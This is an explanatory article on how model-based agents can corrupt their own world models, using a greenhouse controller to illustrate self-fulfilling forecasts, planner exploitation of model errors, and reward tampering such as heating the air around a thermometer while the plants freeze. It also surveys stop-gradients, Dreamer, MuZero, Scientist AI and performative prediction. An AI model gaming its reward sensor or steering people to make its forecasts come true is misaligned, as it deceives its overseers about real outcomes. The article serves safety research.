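# Can model-based agents be constrained against feedback loops that game their world model?

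## How an agent's own optimisation can corrupt its world model

A model-based agent is a computer system that chooses its actions using a model of its surroundings, called a world model. Given what has happened so far and a candidate action, the world model predicts what the agent will observe next. Engineers sometimes write the model by hand from known physics, and sometimes a machine-learning system learns it from recorded data. A planner runs many candidate actions through the model and picks the one with the best predicted results.

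An agent acts in the same world that its model describes, and that world often supplies the model's training data too. A forecast can therefore change the thing it forecasts, and an action can distort the sensor readings the model learns from. A planner that searches hard for good outcomes can also choose plans that look good only because the model overestimates them. In each case the agent's own optimisation, rather than bad luck or missing data, makes the model's predictions diverge from the truth.

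### A controller for a greenhouse

Greenhouse control shows all of this on a small scale. In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) controlled a simulated tomato greenhouse through six inputs, including the boiler (0 to 44 watts per square metre) and the vents (0 for shut, 1 for fully open). The task is hard because the indoor climate responds within minutes but fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop, so a grower pays for a night's heating long before the tomatoes are ready.

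Suppose a grower has a simpler machine of the same kind. It predicts temperature and plant growth, and it sets the heating and the vents. A screen shows its forecasts to the staff, who can still adjust the heating by hand. A single thermometer, mounted close to one of the heating pipes, measures the temperature.

Such an agent tries to maximise a number called its reward. In the tomato study, the reward was fruit revenue minus operating costs, with a penalty whenever the climate went outside set limits. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, and its value is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are. If the controller forecasts 19 °C and the thermometer then shows 21 °C, the squared error is 4. Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce a loss. It calculates how the loss would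 change if each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) changed slightly, then moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Some agents, such as model-free policies, have no world model. A model-free policy learns by trying actions and repeating those that bring reward, without learning to predict observations. Van Laatum and colleagues combined such a policy with a model-based planner to control a simulated greenhouse. The planner found the best sequence of inputs for the next hour, applied the first input and started again at the next step. The policy had trained over many simulated runs, so its choices reflected profits beyond the hour. On 25 weather records held back from the policy's training, the combination scored 54% higher than the policy alone and 80% higher than a planner with the same one-hour horizon. These figures depend on the planner having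 a model without errors, which no real grower has. The same hand-built model served as both the greenhouse and the planner's model of it.

Learning to predict and learning to act differ in the feedback they receive. A reading of 21 °C shows directly which way a forecast of 19 °C should have moved. A decision to open the vents gets no such feedback, because the profit comes weeks later, mixed up with the effects of many other decisions, and nobody observes what would have happened with the vents shut. In his 2019 forum essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski suggests that prediction gets its direction of improvement "for free" and action does not. He calls the essay "slightly crazy" and this part of it conjectural, and he grants that some model-free methods get round the difficulty by averaging over many noisy trials.

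The difference gives designers a reason to train the two abilities separately. The predictive model then learns only to predict accurately. The decision model is what the planner uses to compare actions, and it can be the predictive model itself, a frozen copy of it or an altered version. Working systems do not always keep to this division. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control*, Mallick, Airaldi and colleagues (2024) built a controller that adjusts its prediction model, constraints and cost function together to improve performance. In simulation it clearly outperformed the controllers they compared it with. But it changes the parameters of its prediction model to improve control, whether or not the changes also improve the forecast.

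The grower's controller learns online, meaning that it keeps learning from data its own actions help to produce. An offline learner works through a fixed set of records and then stops. Much of machine learning theory assumes that data points are i.i.d., or drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, like rolls of a single die. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of forecasts that influence their own targets, describes the standard framework as assuming a process "impervious to any model's predictions". The controller violates this assumption daily. If it vents heavily through March, its March data will consist mostly of cool afternoons. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs.

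### Three loops

On a clear evening, the screen shows a forecast of 9 °C for the small hours, so the staff turn up the heating and the temperature never drops below 15 °C. The forecast was reasonable when it was posted, but it turned out wrong because the staff acted on it. A forecast loop exists whenever a prediction influences the outcome it is scored against, or later outcomes. Economists noticed this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Performative Prediction* recounts that Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, held that any economic forecast published with enough authority would move the economy it described. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a navigation system sends a crowd leaving a concert down the fastest road until that road is no longer the fastest.

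A model's forecasts can also change the temperature they predict. Suppose the staff trust the screen so much that they set the thermostat to whatever it shows. Forecasts of 16 °C and 20 °C would then both come true, but perhaps not equally well. If the boiler can hold 16 °C to within half a degree but wanders by two degrees at 20 °C, forecasts of 16 °C have the lower loss. The model is optimised for accuracy, and its forecast affects the loss because the staff act on it, which changes the boiler's output and therefore the temperature. Krueger and colleagues describe the same problem in a content recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting its users better, or by changing its user base into one that is easier to predict.

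An ordinary forecasting error raises the loss, and more data reduces it. When a forecast is self-fulfilling, the loss can fall almost to zero while the tomatoes sit at a temperature nobody chose. When it is self-defeating, the loss stays high, but retraining on fresh data may not fix the problem because each retrained model can shift the data again once it is in use, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. Influence is not bad in itself. A frost warning is useful when it prompts the staff to turn on the heating, and some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can step in and prevent that outcome.

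The search loop doesn't require staff or a screen. Suppose the planner compares a thousand venting schedules every evening. One of them opens the vents fully for ten minutes at dawn and again at dusk, a pattern that appears nowhere in the records. The model predicts that this schedule will produce a large jump in growth that won't happen, and the planner picks it only because of that error.

The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, so the more the model overestimates a plan's reward, the more likely the planner is to choose it. Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing this fault, describes how a policy optimised inside a learned model can discover transitions the model misestimates and use them to collect high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports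 that, in a task where a machine must swing a ball into a cup, the planner commonly tried to tunnel the ball through the bottom of the cup.

A model's ordinary errors make some schedules look better than they are and others worse, but a planner that picks the highest estimate favours the ones that look better. Suppose all thousand schedules are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one euro. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one, which the planner acts on, will typically be a little more than three euros too high. Comparing more schedules makes this overestimate larger. Errors in a real model are less independent, but the bias is in the same direction. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses the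 phrase "planner overfitting", which captures the resemblance to a statistical model that fits the noise in its data.

Whether an error in a world model matters depends on how it affects the model's ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy strictly above another when the true environment ranks them strictly the other way round. By this definition, a large error such as overrating every schedule by the same ten euros is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, while an error of a few cents can reverse the order of two closely matched schedules.

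The planner's search doesn't change the model's parameters. A model that fits all its data well becomes unreliable because the planner applies it to schedules unlike those in the data. An online learner has some protection because it tries the dawn-and-dusk schedule, records no jump in growth and corrects the model after one bad day. An offline learner can't correct its model this way. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed records, adds that model errors become more likely the further a policy moves from the behaviour that produced the records. A planner that searches for schedules with exceptional predicted growth is likely to move far from that behaviour.

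The tampering loop involves the thermometer. Part of the grower's reward depends on keeping the temperature reading inside a target band, and warming the air around one thermometer takes far less heat than warming a greenhouse. If the controls allow it, a controller that optimises the reading can run the nearest pipe hot and leave the others cold, earning a high reward while the plants freeze. Its actions raise the measured reward by affecting the sensor instead of the crop. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the extreme form, an agent that can alter its own inputs however it chooses, and called this ability the "delusion box". Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a smaller case, in which a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have reached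 its destination and stops driving.

Tampering with a thermometer makes its readings false at the times, and in the direction, that raise the reward. A broken thermometer's errors don't depend on what the controller does, and a grower with a second thermometer can measure and correct them. From the tampered readings, the world model wrongly learns that a burst of heat from one pipe warms the greenhouse. That belief still accurately predicts what the thermometer will show, so more data from the same thermometer would only confirm it.

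A controller that decides when to vent using the same thermometer that determines its reward loses useful information if it distorts the reading. Everitt and colleagues judge that this somewhat reduces the incentive to do so. The restraint disappears when the reward and the controller use different sensors.

### Removing, hiding and forbidding

In all three loops, the agent's output can affect a score without doing what the designer intended. Demski's *Partial Agency*, another forum essay from 2019, which opens with the warning "very rough intuitions here", distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate effects on a predictor's score. A predictor's parameters affect its loss legitimately through the quality of the prediction on the case at hand, and possibly illegitimately through that prediction's influence on other cases. Training aims to make "the map match the territory, not the other way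 around".

Can designers keep all optimisation pressure off the illegitimate routes, for instance with stop-gradients, which make training treat a quantity as fixed when it is not? And is this easier with an explicit world model than with a model-free policy? A separate model gives designers a part that they can train and check on accuracy alone, but it also gives the planner something to exploit. A policy that learns only from real greenhouses has no such model to exploit. However, many model-free policies, including the one in the tomato study, train inside a simulator, which is a world model that someone else has built.

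Everitt and colleagues find the routes by drawing diagrams of cause and effect. According to them, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an outcome if the agent can cause it and the outcome raises the observed reward. The controller has no incentive to heat the air around the thermometer if no causal chain runs from its actions, through that air, to the reward. If there is such a chain, an incentive may exist, but whether it does depends on the details of the case.

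One way designers can deal with an unwanted incentive is to remove it, so that the behaviour it encourages no longer improves the score. For example, they could move the thermometer to where the pipe can't affect it, or score the forecaster only on forecasts that nobody saw.

Training can also hide an incentive without removing it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learning algorithm would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. Suppose the forecaster receives credit only for tonight's error. Steering the staff towards habits that make next month's nights easier to predict would still lower its total loss, so the incentive is present, but it is hidden because training does not reinforce the steering. Krueger and colleagues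 warn that a seemingly innocuous change to the algorithm can reveal an incentive that was previously hidden.

Designers can instead forbid the behaviour, for example with a rule that no pipe may run hotter than its neighbours. But the incentive remains, because the planner still gains from any method of warming the thermometer that the rule doesn't cover, such as drawing a thermal screen across that corner.

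An agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents to disregard any benefit that comes through what they call delicate parts of the world, where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily do harm. They stress that the resulting agent neither tries to avoid influencing those parts nor tries to keep them constant. It can disturb them while pursuing something else, so the method is safe only where such side effects are unlikely to do harm. Training the agent to prevent any change would often be worse. For example, a forecaster that tried to keep the staff's heating habits exactly as they were would have to withhold its frost warnings.

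## How agents keep prediction and decision apart

A designer can protect a world model by letting only prediction errors change its parameters. In a separated agent, the model gets no training signal from reward or from the success of the agent's plans, so no update raises a forecast merely because a higher forecast would make some plan look better.

### One night in a separated agent

Suppose the grower's controller updates itself every night. Its predictive model has parameters φ. Its planner has separate parameters θ only if it trains a policy inside the model rather than searching from scratch each time.

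1. The controller adds the day's thermometer readings and its own actions to its records. No parameters change.
2. Gradient descent adjusts φ to reduce the error of the model's forecasts on those records. θ stays fixed, and neither the day's profit nor the planner's score for any schedule enters the calculation.
3. The controller copies φ into a decision model and passes the copy to the planner. Nothing the planner does can alter the copy or the original.
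4. The planner runs candidate schedules through the copy and picks the one with the highest predicted value, or adjusts θ so that the policy does better inside the copy. Only θ changes.
5. The controller carries out the chosen action and the cycle starts again. No parameters change, but the greenhouse does, and so do the next day's records.

The agent also needs a way to turn predicted temperatures and growth into predicted reward. In the strictest version, a separate function does this, such as a list of tomato and gas prices, and the agent never uses that function's errors to update φ.

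Steps 2 and 4 are the only ones that involve learning, and each has its own update rule:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha \nabla_\phi L(\phi;\ \mathrm{sg}(D))$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta J(\theta;\ \mathrm{sg}(\phi))$$

Here L is the prediction error on the records D, J is the value the model predicts for the policy θ, α and β are step sizes, and sg marks a stop-gradient. The second rule would leave φ unchanged even without the stop-gradient, because it differentiates only with respect to θ. The stop-gradient matters when a single optimiser updates all the parameters from one combined loss, which is a common implementation.

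A small example shows what the stop-gradient prevents. Suppose h hours of venting actually add h euros of growth and cost h²/2 euros in lost heat. The model has one parameter, w, its estimate of the growth in euros per hour, so it predicts a profit of wh − h²/2. Fitting w to the records gives w = 1, and a planner using that value picks one hour, for a profit of 50 cents. Now suppose one optimiser chooses w and h together, without a stop-gradient, to minimise the prediction error (w − 1)² minus the predicted profit. Raising w increases the predicted profit, so the optimiser raises it above 1 even though the prediction error grows. It settles at w = 2 and h = 2, where the model predicts a profit of two euros and the grower earns nothing. With the stop-gradient, the predicted profit does not affect w, which stays at 1.

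The stop-gradient in the first rule is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it into the code. The records depend on φ, since earlier versions of the model guided the actions that produced them, but ordinary training software does not compute gradients through the greenhouse. Training therefore does not account for the possibility of lowering the loss by making days easier to predict. That possibility remains, since the agent's behaviour still changes the records. The search loop also remains, since the planner's copy of the model has all the errors of the original.

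### Demski's reason for two levels

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski contrasts prediction with action, which leads him to an architecture much like this one. He claims that because an agent never sees what its other options would have brought, it must get its direction of improvement from something that already has one. The agent first learns to predict value, then uses those predictions to grade its actions.

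If an agent's actions are graded using its predictions, anything that corrupts the predictions also corrupts what the agent learns to do. Demski concludes that we seem "doomed" to a two-level system, in which an "incorruptible" epistemic part supplies the training signal for the instrumental part, which learns to act. As a warning, he points to the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. These were populations of small rules in which each successful rule passed some of its credit back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules could accumulate credit by activating useful ones while contributing nothing.

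He dislikes his own conclusion. He finds it inelegant to run two separate learning procedures, and the protection has a drawback, because a learner with limited computing power needs some way to decide what is worth predicting. He also doubts that a thoroughly goal-directed agent would preserve the division, since one part would maximise utility and the other accuracy, which looks to him like two agents. He offers evolution as a counterexample, because it improves behaviour directly, guided by reproductive success. But he argues that a designer can't copy this without first deciding which artificial organisms get to reproduce.

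The argument is a reason for an agent to learn to predict value before it learns to act. It gives much weaker support to the idea that reward must never influence the predictive part, which rests mostly on the analogy with Holland's parasites. Successful systems differ a good deal in whether they allow that influence.

### What trains the model in working systems

Much of the older work on model-based agents fits the definition fairly well. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues note in *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) that in several classic designs the policy and the value function share no internal representation with the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces a related design from a 1990 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber to its 2018 revival by David Ha and Schmidhuber. In the 2018 version, one network compressed video frames, another forecast the compressed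 frames, and a controller trained on the forecasts instead of the real game.

The Dreamer family descends from this work. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third generation, DreamerV3, which has three networks. The world model predicts what follows each action, the critic estimates the value of each imagined state, and the actor chooses actions. The actor learns only from imagined trajectories of 16 steps. Its loss multiplies the log-probability of each action by an estimate of how much better than expected the action turned out, with a stop-gradient around that estimate. Training can therefore make a successful action more likely, but it can't improve the actor's score by inflating the estimate.

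DreamerV3 still does not strictly separate prediction from decision. Its world model also learns to predict reward, and errors in predicting reward and value help shape the model's internal representations. Hafner and colleagues blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction in one variant, and the gradients from reconstructing the raw input in another. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on reconstruction. The influence of reward is also milder than in the venting example, because an error in predicting reward moves the model towards the reward the agent actually received, whereas the optimiser in that example moved w towards a profit that would never arrive.

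A model like this can also game its own loss by making its targets easier to predict. DreamerV3 forecasts its own compressed descriptions of the input, and one term of the loss trains those descriptions to be more predictable. The network could describe every frame with the same code, which would be trivial to forecast but useless. DreamerV3 guards against this by giving the term a small weight, switching it off once the forecasts are good enough, and requiring the descriptions to contain enough information to rebuild the image. Ni and colleagues analysed the same kind of collapse mathematically. They prove that, with a stop-gradient on the target, training on a squared-error loss can only settle where the model correctly predicts its next internal state on average. They have no such guarantee when gradients flow through the target, because training can then move the target towards the forecast.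 Their proof that the stop-gradient also prevents collapse needs further assumptions, including linearity.

Dreamer 4 is the newest version on the website of its inventor, Danijar Hafner. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train it in three phases, entirely on recorded play of the video game Minecraft:

- They first train a large network to predict video, given the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
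- They then add inputs that specify a task, and train the network to imitate recorded actions and predict rewards while it continues to predict video. The parts that handle the task can read everything else in the network, but nothing else can read them. The video forecast therefore depends on the action taken and not on the goal behind it.
- Finally they freeze the network and train only two small modules, for policy and value, on trajectories that the network generates.

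In the second phase, gradients from imitation and reward reach the shared network. In the third, the network is frozen, so the policy's performance in imagination doesn't change it. The paper reports that unfreezing the network in this phase brings small extra gains but takes more compute, and that the prediction losses must then stay on to preserve what the network has learned.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded data. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so an agent can perform well on a hard task with a frozen model. But Dreamer 4 goes through the cycle only once. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later editions cover Dreamer 4, the data was 2,500 hours of people playing. The agent's actions can't distort such data or expose the model's mistakes.

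*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which learned those games using a different kind of model. The model converts the board or screen into a hidden state, rolls that state forward, and predicts the reward, value and policy at each imagined step. In Ni and colleagues' classification, MuZero has no loss that makes the hidden state match the next real one. The agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". A MuZero-style controller for the greenhouse might never represent temperature if it could predict profit without it, and the grower would then have no temperature forecast to compare with the thermometer. Its training target would also change as its behavior changed, because the value of a situation depends on how the agent acts afterwards.

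Mixing the signals does not necessarily produce a worse model in the end. Ni and colleagues compare phased training, which blocks the agent's gradients from the shared representation, with end-to-end training, which lets them through. They prove that if a network predicts its next internal state correctly and its action values are exactly optimal, the expected reward can be computed from what the network already has, as the value of the action minus the discounted value of the best next action. They take this as a theoretical justification for end-to-end training, similar to the one for phased training. But the theorem assumes the action values are already optimal, and feedback loops do their damage while those values are still wrong.

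### A predictor without a planner

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose to leave out the planner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes their design, Scientist AI, which has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions. Unlike in Dreamer, neither part chooses actions. The long-term plan, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is to train both parts from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the data.

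A grower could ask a system that only makes predictions how likely the pipes are to freeze if the vents stay open. A person or another program would then decide what to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch while the Scientist AI forecasts the likely consequences. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim to limit a system's means of acting and its goal-directedness while its intelligence grows.

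*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets a stricter training rule than the nightly cycle, in which the greenhouse controller learns from days that its own forecasts and actions helped to shape. The paper rules out any feedback loop that would reward the predictor for the effects its forecasts have in use. Other software may still use the forecasts to veto or rank proposed actions, but the results must not be used to compute training gradients for the predictor.

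A predictor trained this way could still turn out dangerous by accident, and the same paper derives a bound on the chance of it:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with roughly equal loss, before training favours any of them. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. The product of the two bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it at most a thousandfold, that chance would be at most one in a million. There is reason to expect a small C_bad, because a dangerous predictor is a "needle in a haystack". Training would need a signal that it was getting closer to find one reliably, and the design is meant to provide no such signal. But if training happens to favour dangerous predictors for some unrelated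 reason, C_bad could be large and the bound would guarantee very little.

Many people want agents rather than advisers. Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin's summary of their interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Such an agent would use the predictor's forecasts to choose actions, so those guarantees would need to cover the search over actions as well as the training signal.

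### One model that predicts and acts

Active inference, a theory of the brain that researchers also use to design agents, does the opposite of Scientist AI and uses one quantity to guide both belief and action. The agent has a probabilistic model of its observations, and its goals enter that model as observations it expects to make. Perception and action both reduce free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between the model and what the agent observes. The agent scores plans on an extension of the same quantity to future observations. If a greenhouse agent expects 20 °C and the thermometer shows 17 °C, it can reduce the mismatch by revising its estimate or by turning on the boiler. A designer can't simply keep the reward signal out of the model, because the goal is part of the model.

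*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes active inference, when applied to standard decision problems, as one form of "control as inference". Under this approach, an agent assumes that it will succeed and infers what it would then be likely to do. Language models used as agents work in a similar way. They learn to predict text and then produce it by sampling from their own predictions, so the same network serves as both policy and world model.

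Even a perfect predictor can fail when it starts to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show this in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's record, without seeing what the expert knew, correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. It also correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model takes the expert's place, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

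A greenhouse agent could make the same mistake. Suppose an experienced grower opened the vents whenever the radio forecast sunshine, and nobody recorded the forecasts. A model trained on the greenhouse records would learn that sun follows venting. An agent using this model might open the vents on a dull morning, take its own action as a sign of sun, and turn the boiler down.

The error comes from a single term in Bayes' rule. Let k be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent observes afterwards. An onlooker watching the expert should use

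$$P(k \mid a, o) \propto P(k)\, P(a \mid k)\, P(o \mid k, a)$$

The middle term, P(a | k), captures what the expert's choice reveals about k. When the agent chose the action itself, without knowing k, the choice reveals nothing and the term has to go:

$$P(k \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(k)\, P(o \mid k, a)$$

The notation do(a) marks the action a as an intervention imposed on the situation from outside. The agent can still learn from the action's effects, but it no longer treats the fact that it took the action as evidence.

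*Shaking the foundations* reports a simulation in which the difference is large. An imitator chooses among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing, it should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if it counts its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so the loss doubles them. Its probability for machine 3 then rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%. One simulated imitator that made this mistake pulled machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In the three runs where the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it explored more and found the best machine. There were only three runs of each kind, so they only illustrate the effect that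 the arithmetic explains.

A designer can build the correction into training. The agent predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who can see the hidden fact, then reveals the right action, and the loss depends on the probability the agent had given it. A stop-gradient prevents gradients from flowing back through the sampled action. Given enough training, the agent's predictions approach those it would make if it treated past actions as interventions. The method requires an available expert who knows the hidden fact, and an agent that can distinguish its own outputs from everyone else's. A chatbot, for example, has to treat a word it wrote as different evidence from the same word typed by the user.

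Conventional world models avoid this error. As Ortega and colleagues point out, actions in ordinary control and reinforcement learning are inputs that select a forecast, and the model assigns them no probability. Such a separated agent draws no conclusions from its own choices, but the expert's hidden knowledge can still distort its forecasts through the records it learns from. If every record came from the expert, a model that takes the choice of box as an input would predict a prize in every box. To correct the model, somebody has to open boxes without knowing where the prize is.

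An agent can supply such records itself. Douglas and colleagues found that retraining a model on its own actions repairs this delusion and a related failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. Their example of incoherence is a game in which players pick three cards. A player who picks three diamonds always wins, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time, and everyone else loses. Among people who play at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model trained on their games to imitate winners will usually start with a heart too. A diamond would be better for a player who could count on making the right later picks, but the random players usually didn't follow a first diamond with two more.

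Neither failure comes from inaccurate prediction, so a larger model or more data of the same kind will not fix either one. For incoherence, Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on the games it wins leads, in the limit, to an optimal policy. The proof covers finite games with a win-or-lose reward and requires a starting policy that gives every move a nonzero probability. In the card game, the odds of starting with a diamond double with each round of retraining, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1.

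Douglas and colleagues ran two small experiments. In the first, a model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from experts who knew the code. The correct setting of five switches changed each time, and the model could not see it. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, reduced a measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. In the second, a noughts-and-crosses player that moved first scored 0.71 on average, counting a draw as half a win, and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. The measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, which is consistent with a theorem about the limit but doesn't confirm it. They leave full-scale language models to future work.

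Retraining a model on its own output can also make it worse. *Shaking the foundations* warns that a language model that learns from a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions. The padlock model improved because its records included the lock's response, and a separated agent collects the same kind of evidence whenever it acts and records the result. The proof about incoherence instead keeps only the games that ended in reward, so reward determines what the model learns to predict. A separated agent can't use that repair on its predictive model without giving up the separation.

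## When a prediction changes what it predicts

When people act on a forecast, the forecaster can lower its loss by describing the night ahead more accurately or by leading the staff to make it easier to describe. Writing the loss as L(θ, D(θ)) shows both routes. θ here stands for the forecaster's parameters, as is usual in work on this problem, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once people can see the forecasts and react to them. Because θ occurs twice, a small change in it affects the loss through two terms:

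$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\,\frac{dD}{d\theta}}_{\text{influence}}$$

The accuracy term is the change in loss from making different forecasts of the same data. The influence term is the further change from causing different data. A stop-gradient around D(θ) removes the influence term, and ordinary training omits it.

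### Why training gives no credit for influence

A forecast can also affect later nights. Suppose the controller could get the staff to follow a fixed heating routine by slightly distorting Monday's forecast. The distortion would raise Monday's loss by 0.04, but the routine would lower Tuesday's by 0.10, so the total loss would fall by 0.06.

In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that gradient descent will not normally teach a model to shade Monday's forecast so that Tuesday's is easier to get right. The error on Monday's forecast pushes the parameters away from shading. The error on Tuesday's forecast strengthens the parameters that produced it, because it was accurate. But the gradient is calculated with Tuesday's conditions held fixed, so the parameters get no credit for having made those conditions easier to predict.

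The manipulation could survive if the same parameters happened to shade the forecast on Monday and exploit the routine on Tuesday. Demski thinks this would be fragile. Other parts of the network may forecast routine nights just as well without shading anything, and they would take a share of Tuesday's credit. He compares them to parasites, which benefit from the manipulation without helping to sustain it. If the shading parameters kept only 0.03 of Tuesday's gain, that would not make up for the 0.04 they lose on Monday, and training would gradually weaken them.

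This kind of training is myopic, meaning it credits an output only with its effect on the current instance. Reinforcement learning explicitly tracks how actions affect reward over time, so it would credit Monday's shading with Tuesday's gain. A myopic predictor therefore ends up with a higher total loss than it could have, which Demski considers good.

Demski offers the argument as a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can formalise it. Researchers also dispute how much of the effect comes from i.i.d. data, and an optimiser that arose inside the predictor might behave differently. Results are better established for the case where a forecast influences its own outcome. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider a forecaster that takes a gradient step on each outcome as it arrives. On average, that step contains only the accuracy term.

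### Where retraining settles

Even if a model leaves out the influence term, the staff still react to the screen, and the next model learns from the nights they have changed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a general theory of this process. In one of its examples, a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

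The theory distinguishes two kinds of model that a designer might hope to end up with. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, D(\theta_{PS}))$$

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that the candidate would bring about:

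$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, D(\theta))$$

Suppose the greenhouse screen shows the probability p that the boiler will run overnight. A low figure leads some staff to shut the boiler off before they go home, so the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5p. The first model forecasts 0.9, and the boiler then runs on 65% of nights. A model retrained on those nights forecasts 0.65, and the boiler runs on 52.5% of nights. Further rounds give forecasts of 0.525 and 0.4625, approaching 0.4. At 0.4 the forecast matches the true probability, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so retraining no longer changes it. The expected squared error is then 0.24, all of it from the randomness of an event with probability 0.4.

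Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and the smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. If the data shift by one unit, the retrained parameters shift by at most β/γ, which then shifts the data by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining moves the model less than the one before. In the boiler example, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 2, so the distance from 0.4 halves each round.

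The 2023 overview *Performative Prediction* points out that the theorem does not require any model to be able to forecast perfectly. But Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the guarantee disappears if any one of its conditions on the loss and the data fails. The loss of a large neural network is not generally convex in the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters, and uses repeated retraining to look for a stable classifier.

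Strong reactions to a forecast can keep retraining from settling on a stable one. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) recounts a classic case in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price, and the growers who believe him change their plans. Frost warnings in the greenhouse can have the same effect. Suppose the staff heat harder after a higher forecast, p, so that the chance of frozen pipes is 0.9 − 1.5p, or zero if that is negative. Starting from a forecast of 0.4, retraining gives 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.225. The swings grow until the forecasts alternate between 0.9 and zero, with each one bringing about the outcome the other predicted.

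Smaller updates solve this problem. If each round moves the forecast only a fifth of the way towards the observed frequency, the forecasts are 0.4, 0.38, 0.37, 0.365 and so on, approaching the true value of 0.36. Treutlein and Hudson prove a local version of this result. Let r(p) be the true probability when the forecast is p. If the slope of r at a true forecast is less than 1, however negative, small enough gradient steps that start nearby converge to that forecast. Full retraining converges only if the slope is between −1 and 1.

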